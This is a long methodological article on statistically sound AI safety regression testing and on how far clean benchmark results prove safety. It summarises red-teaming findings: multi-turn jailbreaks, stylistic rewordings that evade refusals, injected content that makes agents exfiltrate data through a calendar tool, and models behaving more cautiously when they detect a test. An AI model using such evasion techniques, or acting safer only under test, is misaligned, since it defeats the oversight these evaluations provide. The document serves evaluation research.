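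Drift also includes random variation between runs. Suppose that 40 of the 500 prompts each have a 25% chance of producing a failure, and the rest never do. Version A would fail on 10 prompts in an average run. Two runs of version A would give different results on about 15 prompts, a drift of 3% without any update. The company should therefore run version A twice and measure the drift between those runs before interpreting the drift between A and B.

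### Running each prompt more than once

McNemar's test remains valid when responses vary randomly, because a prompt with the same chance of failing in both versions is as likely to change in one direction as in the other. But the variation makes a real difference harder to detect, and it makes the list of new failures unreliable. If each version is run once, a prompt that fails 10% of the time in both has a 9% chance of passing with A and failing with B, which looks like a regression.

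Rerunning only the 14 prompts that got worse, and dropping any that now pass, favours version B, because some of the 480 prompts it passed would fail on a second attempt. It is fairer to rerun all 24 prompts on which either version failed, the same number of times on both versions, and to judge those prompts on the new results alone.

Running the whole suite several times is better if the company can afford it. Ten runs of 500 prompts give 5,000 responses per version, but those responses are not all independent. Suppose one prompt never fails with A and fails all ten times with B, and nothing else changes. Treating the ten pairs of responses as independent would give a *p* of 0.002. The company can be confident that this prompt now fails, but a change in one prompt out of 500 is weak evidence about other attacks.

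To avoid the error, the company can calculate each prompt's failure rate under each version and analyze the 500 differences. A program randomly swaps the labels A and B for each prompt, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The *p* value is the share of these shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. With one run per prompt, this is McNemar's test again. The program should also swap each cluster of near-duplicate prompts as a group, just as it swaps all runs of one prompt together.

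### Separate categories and many comparisons

Breaking the results down by category can reveal a regression that the total score hides. According to *RADE*, a small average loss can still be harmful if it is concentrated in rare cases with severe consequences. The paper proposes limits on severe failures, both on average and for each affected group of people. A system that exceeds these limits can't make up for it by doing better elsewhere.

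Tests on small categories have little statistical power. Suppose 50 of the 500 prompts try to extract medical records, and version B fails on 5 that version A handled and improves on none. The exact *p* is 0.0625. Even with no improvements, version B would have to fail on at least six such prompts for *p* to fall below 0.05.

Testing many categories creates the opposite problem. With 20 independent categories and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.25%. A category would then need at least ten changes, all for the worse, to count as significant, so someone who followed the rule strictly would approve a version with nine new leaks of medical records.

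These calculations test whether failures have become more common across a category, including on similar prompts that nobody tested. The company can check whether the five observed leaks are real by rerunning the prompts on both versions. If the leaks recur and version A still doesn't leak, the company has found five faults and can stop the release for that reason. Before the test, it can name the few categories that matter most and plan to treat a surprising result in any other category as a reason to write more prompts on that subject.

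The same problem arises when a tester tries several settings and reports only the best result. According to a note that Fortune (2026) found on OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, the model's scores "are the maximum at any effort", meaning the highest at any level of reasoning. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran the tests. Even if the setting had no effect, the best of four equally noisy scores would be about one standard deviation too high on average.

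Choosing the highest score can be misleading, depending on what the test measures. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic saved several versions during training and used the highest score that any of them achieved on tests of dangerous capabilities. That is cautious, because a higher score on those tests means more danger. For a safety comparison, the company should use the same setting for both versions and choose it in advance. OpenAI ran its safety tests for the August versions of GPT-5.6 at their lowest reasoning settings because most usage happens there. This is sensible for estimating ordinary behaviour, though an attacker could pick a different setting.

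### Finding no change and ruling out a regression

OpenAI's statement that the regression on hate isn't significant means that chance could plausibly explain it. Astra could still be less safe than Sol on those prompts. In a test with ten prompts, for example, at least six would have to get worse before the paired test showed a significant difference, so it could easily miss a smaller decline. The larger the decline the test could have missed, the less reassuring the result is.

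To show that version B is no worse, the company needs a non-inferiority test, which requires it to decide in advance how much worse it would accept. Suppose it sets the margin at one percentage point. Version A fails on 10 of the 500 prompts and version B on 12, with 6 new failures and 4 fixes. The difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.75), but the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the increase is 1.4 points, so the company can't rule out an increase larger than the margin.

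The company could settle this by testing more prompts. If both versions have the same failure rate and 2% of prompts produce different outcomes on the two versions, it would need about 1,240 prompts for an 80% chance of ruling out a one-percentage-point increase in the failure rate. It would need about 4,950 for the same chance of ruling out a half-point increase.

A very large suite can produce a statistically significant but acceptable result. With 50,000 prompts and the same amount of drift, an increase of 0.2 points would be highly significant, but its confidence interval would lie well below the one-point margin. Whether 0.2 points is tolerable depends on what the failures are.

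Release gates often use a fixed pass rate instead. Chishti and colleagues give an example gate that requires a pass rate above 95% in one category, and acknowledge choosing their thresholds by intuition. In a category of 25 prompts, this threshold allows one failure. A version with a true pass rate of 96% would be wrongly blocked about 26% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% would get through about 27% of the time.

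Their rule of allowing no security violations has a different weakness, because it gets stricter as the company runs more tests. Suppose the current version has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation in each response. It would pass 500 tests without a violation 61% of the time, but only 8% of the time if the company ran every prompt five times. The gate would then usually reject a version that customers already use. Failing the gate could be a good reason to fix that version, but it isn't evidence that the update made anything worse. Running the current version through the gate as well would distinguish an existing problem from a new one.

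### Tests that measure different things

Statistical analysis can't make a comparison valid if the two scores measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make it meaningful to compare attack success rates. They treat a score as an estimate of the underlying probability that attacks succeed. That probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker has, and the conditions of the attack, such as the number of attempts.

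Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity means that each score validly measures its own probability. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one. The comparison would be meaningless even if the trial included a million patients and recorded every death correctly.

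**Number of attempts.** One study reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack got 392 responses to each request and counted as successful if the response that a scoring model rated highest was harmful. The older attack got one response. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a request with only a 1% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time.

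Even if both versions get the same number of attempts per prompt, that number can change how they compare. Suppose version A fails every time on 5 of the 500 prompts and never on the others, while version B has a 1% chance of failing on every prompt. With one attempt per prompt, both have an attack success rate of about 1%. With 50 attempts, version A's rate is still 1%, but version B's is about 39%. A company that expects persistent attackers would miss this regression if it tested each prompt only once.

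Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its words. Chouldechova and colleagues tested two Llama 2 models at 49 combinations of temperature and related settings, collecting 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests at every combination. The share of responses that were harmful stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The chance that at least one of the 49 responses to a request was harmful rose with temperature, because many requests that almost never produced a harmful response at low temperatures had a small chance of producing one at higher temperatures.

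When comparing models, the company should normally keep the temperature the same. If the update also changes the product's temperature, the company should test version B at the new temperature, because that is what customers will use. Also testing version B at the old temperature would show how much of any change in the score comes from the temperature.

A new judge may make different errors from the old one, which affects measurement validity even if the definition of harm stays the same. If the definition also changes, for example to count a customer's city as part of the address, conceptual coherence is affected too. Having the new judge score the stored responses of both versions addresses the change in definition. It doesn't fully solve the validity problem, because a judge can make different errors on different models.

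If the system prompt changed along with the model, the company has to decide whether it is comparing models or products. Suppose version A fails on 2% of prompts with the old system prompt, and version B fails on 4% with the old one and 2% with the new one. The model has regressed, but the product has not, because the new system prompt offsets the difference. Anthropic described a similar situation with Fable 5. The company could also test version A with the new system prompt. If its failure rate fell to 1%, the company would learn that it could have improved the product by changing only the prompt.

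Settings can also be wrong by accident. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publishing the card, because it had misconfigured the test. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that problems like this often can't be corrected afterwards unless the testers kept very detailed records. The company should store every response along with the model version, settings, system prompt and judge.

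Their conditions also apply to the prompts. In one published set, they checked ten prompts that supposedly broke OpenAI's policy on political activities. One clearly did, seven were borderline, and two clearly didn't. If version B became better at recognising harmless requests, it would answer more of these prompts and appear less safe.

A published comparison can meet some of these conditions and leave doubt about others. The Astra card reports an outside test with 1,810 attacks hidden in material that an agent reads. At 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. The number of attempts was the same for both, as coherence requires. But OpenAI describes the Astra model as a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" and doesn't say in the accompanying text whether Sol had safeguards enabled too. If it didn't, some of the improvement could come from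 the safeguards.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The 32.5-point gap is too large to be due to chance in a set of any reasonable size. However, the prompts may not be representative. If they were chosen because they worked on older models, they would exaggerate the gain.

### Planting a known fault

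A company can check whether its regression suite works by breaking a safeguard on purpose. Software engineers do something similar in mutation testing, where they insert small bugs into a program to see whether the tests detect them. The company might copy version A into a closed test environment, delete the address rule from the system prompt, and run the copy through the release gate as if it were an ordinary update. If the copy passes, the suite or the gate is inadequate.

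Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, tested a release gate in this way, using GPT-4.1 to sort customer support and IT tickets. The gate treats policy compliance as a hard requirement, so a high overall score can't compensate for a violation. Maiorano removed key safety constraints from the prompt and ran 60 tickets from each dataset. The share of responses that complied with policy fell from 0.97 to zero for customer support and from 0.93 to zero for IT, and the gate rejected both copies. The share of customer support tickets sent to the right department rose by 7 points, so a gate that checked only sorting accuracy would have recorded an improvement.

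The gate detected a fall in compliance from 97% to zero, but this was an easy test. Five tickets would be enough to reveal a fall that large, and real regressions are usually much smaller.

Maiorano also planted a subtler fault that changed how the model sorted tickets. Compliance fell by 0.08 for customer support and 0.02 for IT, and the gate rejected both. The published IT rates correspond to 4 violations in 60 tickets before the change and 5 in 59 after. The gate also checked whether the model completed the whole task correctly, and that rate fell by 3 points. A gate that rejects changes this small may also reject systems that haven't changed. If the violation rate is about 7% and results are independent, a second run of the same system would show more violations than the first about 43% of the time. Every variant that Maiorano reports running through the gate contained a fault, so the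 results can't show how often the gate raises a false alarm.

A better trial would include copies with faults of several sizes and some with no fault. The company could plant a small fault by removing the address rule from a random 2% of requests. It should run each copy several times without telling the reviewers which is which, then count how many faults the gate caught and how many unchanged copies it rejected. Someone who hasn't seen the test prompts should choose the faults, because the people who wrote the suite will tend to think of failures it already covers.

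In the worked example, the failure rate doubled and the paired test detected the change. If the company repeated the comparison with 500 fresh prompts, and the true rates of new failures and fixes matched those in the example, the test would fail to reach significance, and so miss the regression, about 40% of the time.

Maiorano's results also contain a regression that nobody planted. The paper compares two ordinary versions of the sorting prompt and presents the second mainly as faster, with similar or slightly better accuracy. The detailed results show that policy violations rose from 16 to 66 in 600 customer support tickets and from 26 to 75 in 600 IT tickets, even though the second version had extra policy reminders. Compliance fell by about 8 points in both datasets. A planted fault of that size would be more realistic than one that reduces compliance to zero.

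## How much safety does a clean result prove?

Suppose the judge labels none of version B's responses to the 500 prompts as harmful. A system that fails on 1 prompt in 500 on average would still produce this clean result about 37% of the time, so version B's failure rate could still be above zero. The company can calculate the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the result, and how much the result should change its beliefs. Both calculations depend on assumptions that adversarial prompt sets often violate.

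### The rule of three

If each of *n* independent prompts has a chance *p* of producing a failure, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded, and the approximation is called the rule of three. It gives 0.6% for the company's 500 prompts and just under 0.6% for the 520 in AdvBench. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized the rule in a 1983 article about medical studies in which nothing had gone wrong.

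The bound isn't an estimate of the failure rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, warns that the rule can make a side effect that nobody saw in a trial look more common than it is.

The bound also gets much weaker when the company splits the results into categories. If 50 of the 500 prompts target medical records, a clean result on those 50 allows a failure rate of up to 5.8%. With 20 categories of 25 prompts, the bound for each category is 11%, or about 21% if the company wants to be 95% confident in all 20 bounds at once. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops bounds for cases where many kinds of failure are possible and none has appeared.

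Most importantly, the bound applies only to prompts like those tested. A system could pass the test and still fail on every request of a common kind that the test omits. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another and 0.06 to the real queries. Most of those queries were ordinary, so this doesn't show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

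### How far a clean result should change beliefs

Kaur's main calculation compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the system has an elevated failure rate $p_u$. Under the second, it has an acceptable rate $p_s$. The chance of a clean run is $(1-p_u)^n$ under the first and $(1-p_s)^n$ under the second, so the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the odds of elevated risk before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A ratio of 0.5 halves the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. To bring the ratio down to a chosen value τ, the company needs

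$$n\geq\frac{\ln\tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u-p_s}$$

The table shows the results when the acceptable rate is half the elevated one.

| Elevated and acceptable rates | Clean prompts to halve the odds | Clean prompts to cut them tenfold | Ratio after 520 clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 0.07 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 0.77 |
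| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 0.97 |

Suppose the company initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely. In the first row, 520 clean results cut the probability of elevated risk from 50% to about 7%. In the second row, they cut it only to 44%. Clean results are weaker evidence about rarer failures, because a short test would probably miss them at either rate.

The value of τ should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur multiplies the starting odds by how many times as bad an unsafe release is as an unnecessary delay, then sets τ to 1 divided by the result. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad and the starting odds are even, τ is 0.01. The company would then need 915 clean prompts in the first row and 9,204 in the second.

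A clean result may be unlikely even for an acceptable system. A system with a failure rate of 0.5% would pass all 458 prompts only about 10% of the time. It would usually fail a few, and the company would then have to weigh those failures instead of a clean result. The number of clean prompts needed also depends on setting the acceptable rate at half the elevated rate. If the alternative were a system that never fails, 230 clean prompts would cut the odds of the elevated rate tenfold.

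### One failure against a clean sheet

With one failure in *n* prompts, the likelihood ratio becomes

$$\Lambda_1=\frac{p_u}{p_s}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}$$

When the elevated failure rate is twice the acceptable one, a single failure doubles the odds of elevated risk, and the remaining clean responses reduce them. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure and 519 clean responses would raise the odds by 54%, while 520 clean responses would lower them by 23%.

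The two results carry equal evidence when the elevated rate is approximately

$$p^{\times}\approx\frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)},\qquad r=\frac{p_s}{p_u}$$

For 520 prompts and *r* = 0.5, this crossing rate is 0.133%. Below that rate, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, and above it the reverse is true.

The second half of that statement is less surprising than it sounds. At an elevated rate of 1%, we would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is also evidence for the safer hypothesis. Seeing one failure cuts the odds of elevated risk about sevenfold, and a clean result cuts them about fourteenfold. A single failure is evidence of elevated risk only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%. Between 0.133% and 0.27%, a clean result is stronger evidence against elevated risk than a single failure is for it.

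A failure is also useful in a way that the ratio doesn't measure. If the company can reproduce a leaked address, it knows that the system can leak addresses, which no number of clean responses could rule out, and it has an example to work on.

### Telling safe systems from unsafe ones

The same reasoning applies to any way of looking for failures. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one trial finds a failure in an unsafe system, and $q_0$ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable system. The ratio after *n* clean trials is $[(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)]^n$, so the value of a clean result depends on both $q_1$ and $q_0$.

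Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers for attack campaigns by skilled testers. If a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts for the same reduction if unsafe systems failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both kinds of system, a clean result would provide no evidence of safety. The success rate against unsafe systems is 90% in both campaigns, so that rate alone can't show how much evidence a clean result provides.

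Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because testers choose each prompt in response to earlier answers. Counting the prompts separately would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

The company can estimate both chances for its own suite with the planted-fault trial described earlier. If the suite finds failures in 90% of the copies with the address rule deleted and in 10% of the unchanged copies, a clean run divides the odds that version B has a similar fault by nine. Version B could still have other faults that the suite rarely detects.

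### An audit of eight suites

Kaur applied these methods to eight published suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 items. For two models with failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference ranged from 14.9% to 59.3% across the suites. It was 22.6% for AdvBench and 18.7% for HarmBench. Reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model, although a paired test would need fewer if the models tended to fail on the same prompts.

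The suites are better at ruling out a high failure rate in a single model. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 in a row, and seven of the eight suites are at least that long. But a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59.4% of the time, and every prompt in the longest suite 12.2% of the time.

Kaur assumed the failure rates and did not run the suites on any models, so the audit covers only sample sizes. One of the eight suites uses harmless prompts to test for over-refusal, and another consists of multiple-choice questions, so a clean result on either would mean something different from a clean result on the other six. The AdvBench figures are too favourable because they treat all 520 prompts as independent, although many are near-duplicates.

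### Independent trials

Suppose the company's 500 prompts are 50 requests, each worded in ten ways, and the system treats all ten wordings alike. The company then has 50 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to about 6%.

Real prompts usually fall between these extremes. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 500 prompts are equivalent to about 263 independent prompts, which gives a bound of roughly 1.1%. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends modeling the correlation itself where it matters.

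Readers also need to know what counts as a trial. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 described a test of 328 prompts with five responses each, in which four prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Readers can calculate, with 95% confidence, that the model failed on between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts. They can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, because the report counted prompts rather than responses.

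Testing each prompt once can miss rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When each model gave its single most predictable response, Olmo-3-7B produced harmful output for 0.3% of the requests and Llama-3.1-8B for 1.6%. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, Olmo produced at least one harmful output for 17.9% of the requests and Llama for 74.0%.

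Part of that increase could come from false alarms by the judge, a version of StrongREJECT, since even a tiny error rate adds up over 10,000 responses. But rare failures do occur, and testing only one response per prompt will miss most of them.

Angell and colleagues also found a cheaper way to measure them. They alter a copy of the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect *k* answers from the copy, and correct for the alteration:

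$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge classifies answer $x_i$ as harmful and 0 otherwise. If the altered copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and could estimate a failure rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so a customer of a hosted model can't use it.

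A precise measurement of one prompt is weak evidence about similar prompts. When the researchers had a model reword each request without trying to craft an attack, the estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from less than one in a million to 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings.

A clean result also depends on the sampling settings. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to one prompt at two temperatures and found no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. A clean result at the lower temperature would not have covered a product that uses the higher one.

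### The judge

A clean result means the judge flagged nothing. If the judge catches only a share *s* of harmful responses, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes roughly 3/(*sn*). For 500 prompts, this is 0.67% with a judge that catches 90% of failures and 3% with one that catches 20%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to analysing medical studies, likewise tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a trial reports none.

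A program that checks for one way of causing a harm can miss another. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, tested a defence that removed dangerous tools from an agent running on GPT-4o mini. The attack success rate fell from 40% to zero. But in one episode the agent still sent the attacker's content to an outside address through a calendar tool. The benchmark missed this because it checked only for an email.

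### Behaviour under test

The calculations also assume that the system behaves the same way in the test as in use. If a model detected the test and became more cautious throughout, 500 clean responses would mostly reflect that single change, and adding more prompts would reveal little about its behaviour in use.

Evidence that models answer differently when they recognize a test is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which written remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, and another in which awareness of being tested raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on the FORTRESS benchmark. In a third study, training on documents that described how evaluations worked made models score as safer, even though the models never mentioned being tested.

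*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the results conflict. The team found neurons whose activity changed when a model wrote that it was being tested. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their usual level almost eliminated such remarks, and the model QwQ-32B refused fewer harmful requests. But the loss of the remarks accounted for only 4–10% of the fall in refusals, while about half came from a part of the neurons' output that affects refusal directly.

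An experiment that suppresses test awareness can therefore weaken refusals by accident and exaggerate how much worse a model would behave in use. It can also understate the difference, because a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. If a company searches version B's reasoning for remarks about being tested and finds none, it has only weak evidence that the clean result will hold in use.

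### From failure rates to risk in use

Risk depends on how often a model fails on a request, how often people make that request, and how much harm a failure does, so even an accurate failure rate measures only part of it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% covered only known risks that their designers had defined in advance. Pass or fail rates were the main or only measure in 79%. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative.

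They propose multiplying the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are:

$$\text{calibrated frequency}=(1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{prevalence}$$

Their example combines refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, with the share of each type of request in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The printed results for the last two categories don't match the inputs. An appendix gives the same two refusal rates the other way round, and with those the results make sense. The main table seems to have swapped the two categories' refusal rates and results but not their shares. The results below are expected unrefused requests per 100,000.

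| Category | Prevalence | Printed refusal rate | Printed result | Recalculated from printed inputs | Using the appendix's refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 95.1% | 7 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 80.6% | 1,150 | 153 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 84.8% | 120 | 901 | 1,150 |

The correction changes which category looks worst. In the printed table, violence and extremism produce almost ten times as many unrefused requests as sexual content, but the appendix's figures show the reverse. The paper's general point still holds, because refusal rates between 81% and 98% correspond to frequencies that differ about a thousandfold.

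The frequencies are rough. WildChat's users may not resemble another product's, and real requests in a category may be milder than the benchmark's prompts. A response that isn't a refusal also isn't necessarily harmful.

The company can weight a clean result in the same way. Suppose all 500 prompts tried to extract another customer's address, and one in 10,000 real requests tries to do the same. An upper bound of 0.6% on the success rate of those attempts then means up to 0.6 leaks per million requests, as long as the real attempts resemble the tested ones.

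Weighting by use can also hide differences between models. Yu and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm to US teenagers in conversations about suicide attempts was about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5, although both models responded inadequately 12.5% of the time. The gap comes from their assumption that ChatGPT has about 20 times as many of these conversations. Per conversation, their figures imply more potential harm from Sonnet 5. The total helps identify where a problem affects the most people, but it is a poor way to choose the safer model.

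### Severity

A rare catastrophic failure and a common minor one count the same in a pass rate, as the leaked addresses and rude replies did in the earlier example. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

Owiredu-Ashley grades the severity of an agent's actions on seven levels, according to whether they are reversible, affect other people or give someone new access. One defence lowered the attack success rate from 48% to 40%, but episodes at the two most severe levels rose from one to three. With only about 50 episodes in each condition, that increase could easily be chance. The example still shows why a lower attack success rate isn't enough to establish that a defence has reduced harm.

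Some benchmarks combine severity with the quality of the answer. *SciHazard* (2026) scores each response as

$$S=H\times R\times\frac{E+N}{8}$$

*H* is the severity of the hazard from 1 to 5, and *R* is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise. *E* and *N*, each from 1 to 4, rate how usable the answer is and how much new risk it adds. A fully usable answer scores 5 if it is about the worst hazard and 1 if it is about the mildest. Five of the mildest failures therefore count as much as one of the worst, which seems far too few if the worst hazard could kill thousands of people.

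A monetary scale does not have that limit. Yu and colleagues estimate that copyright violations cost a platform with 1,000 daily users about $10,000 a year. They multiply the benchmark failure rate by the number of relevant requests, the chance of a lawsuit and the typical damages. For typical damages, they use an average on a logarithmic scale, about $31,600 per award, which gives little weight to the largest awards. If awards follow a bell curve on that scale, as their cut-offs suggest, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher, and so is the expected cost.

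The company should report a separate bound for the failures it fears most and decide what rate it could tolerate. If that rate is one in a million, the company would need about three million independent prompts with no failures to establish it. Kaur recommends that developers in this position say that a clean result can't certify the category, and name the other evidence they are relying on.

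## Why can a model pass and still fail in use?

Even a very large test covers only requests like those in the suite, sent to the system as it was at the time. Attackers can use wording or styles not in the suite, spread an attack over a long conversation, or reach the model through another interface. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and its weights may change afterwards.

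### Familiar prompts

Published test prompts can end up in training data, so a model may score well partly because it has seen the prompts before. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which label prompts as safe or unsafe so that a product can block the unsafe ones. A diagram in the paper gives detection rates of 54–91% on 1,300 public prompts and 3–50% on 145 new ones. However, the paper's table of individual models gives 24–51% on the new prompts, and the 3% seems to be the average for the hardest category.

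The two sets also have different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts. The paper's totals imply that 500 of the public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the new ones were, so a guardrail that let almost everything through would do much better on the public set. The last two columns below use the published totals to correct for this. They show ranges because the paper doesn't report how each model did on the 10 harmless new prompts.

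| Guardrail model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard had a real drop of more than 50 points.

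Memorisation could explain that drop, but so could harder prompts. Young wrote the new prompts to hide their intent behind plausible contexts, whereas many public prompts are openly harmful. Most guardrails did poorly even on public jailbreaks. Across all the models, error rates were about 55% on two public collections of jailbreaks, compared with 9–28% on the plain requests in one public benchmark. Qwen3Guard is an exception, since it must have caught at least 88% of those public jailbreaks to reach its score. Its training data may have included them, or it may just be a better classifier that is weak against the new style. Young accepts that the study can't prove memorisation. A fairer test would compare the public jailbreaks with new ones of the same style and difficulty.

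Familiar prompts can also make a model look worse. In *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, Aithos used a prompt from a 2023 study that tempts a model into insider trading. It wrote 200 versions with the same meaning, in four groups by length, and ran each one 100 times per model. Llama 3.3 broke the insider trading rule in more than 85% of runs of the published prompt, but in about 1% of runs of much shorter versions. For Qwen 3, the rates were about 31% and almost zero. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time.

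Aithos suggests that training on the prompt may have made the newer models more sensitive to it. The evidence is weak, because several older models also did worst on wording close to the published prompt, including some whose training data ended before its publication. The prompt became well known because it made GPT-4 misbehave, so it may be unusually hard for other models too. Qwen 3 failed about as often on rewordings of similar length, which suggests that length or structure mattered more than the exact words.

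A single prompt is a poor test of whether a model follows a rule. The company should test each important rule with several rewordings of the same prompt, in addition to the new prompts it generates for each release.

### A different style

In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite harmful requests in styles borrowed from the humanities while keeping their original aims. Across 31 models, the attack success rate was 3.84% for the original requests and 55.75% for the benchmark overall.

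Three model judges labelled each response by majority vote, and people reviewed uncertain cases. The judges probably made more mistakes on the rewritten prompts, because a long literary analysis is harder to label than a refusal. But they would have had to wrongly flag about 54% of harmless responses to account for the whole increase. In the earlier study of judges under attack, only 22% of the flagged responses were harmful. If the same were true here, the real rate of harmful responses would be about 12%, still three times the rate on the original requests.

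Anthropic reports a milder version of the same weakness in Claude Opus 4.6, which reliably refused ordinary requests for help making controlled drugs but occasionally complied with equivalent requests in a different form.

The 55.75% result shows that a low score on plainly worded requests is weak evidence about disguised ones. It doesn't estimate how often disguised requests succeed in use, because the researchers were building on styles that had already worked. The company could rewrite some of its own prompts in several styles, and add harmless requests in the same styles to catch over-refusal.

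### Longer conversations

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so benefits if customers think models need more protection. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and about 466 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. The table shows attack success rates for some of the models.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
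|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Conley and Chang conclude that single-prompt results don't reliably predict results in longer conversations. That seems right, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of length. An attacker who can hold a conversation could always open with the single prompt, so allowing more turns can't make a model safer. Amazon's Nova models must therefore have done better in the longer conversations because the two tests used different attacks, which could also explain some of Gemini's increase.

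The rates also come from a deliberately difficult test, in which Cisco's team included prompts with high success rates and ran the models without a product's system prompt or filters. Chang told Help Net Security that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". The average conversation contained 4.8 attacks, so there are fewer independent results than attacks. The share of conversations with at least one successful attack is probably higher than the share of attacks that succeeded.

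To measure the effect of conversation length, the company could pursue each of 100 forbidden goals twice, once with a single prompt and once in a conversation that starts with that prompt. For regression testing, it would compare versions A and B separately in each format.

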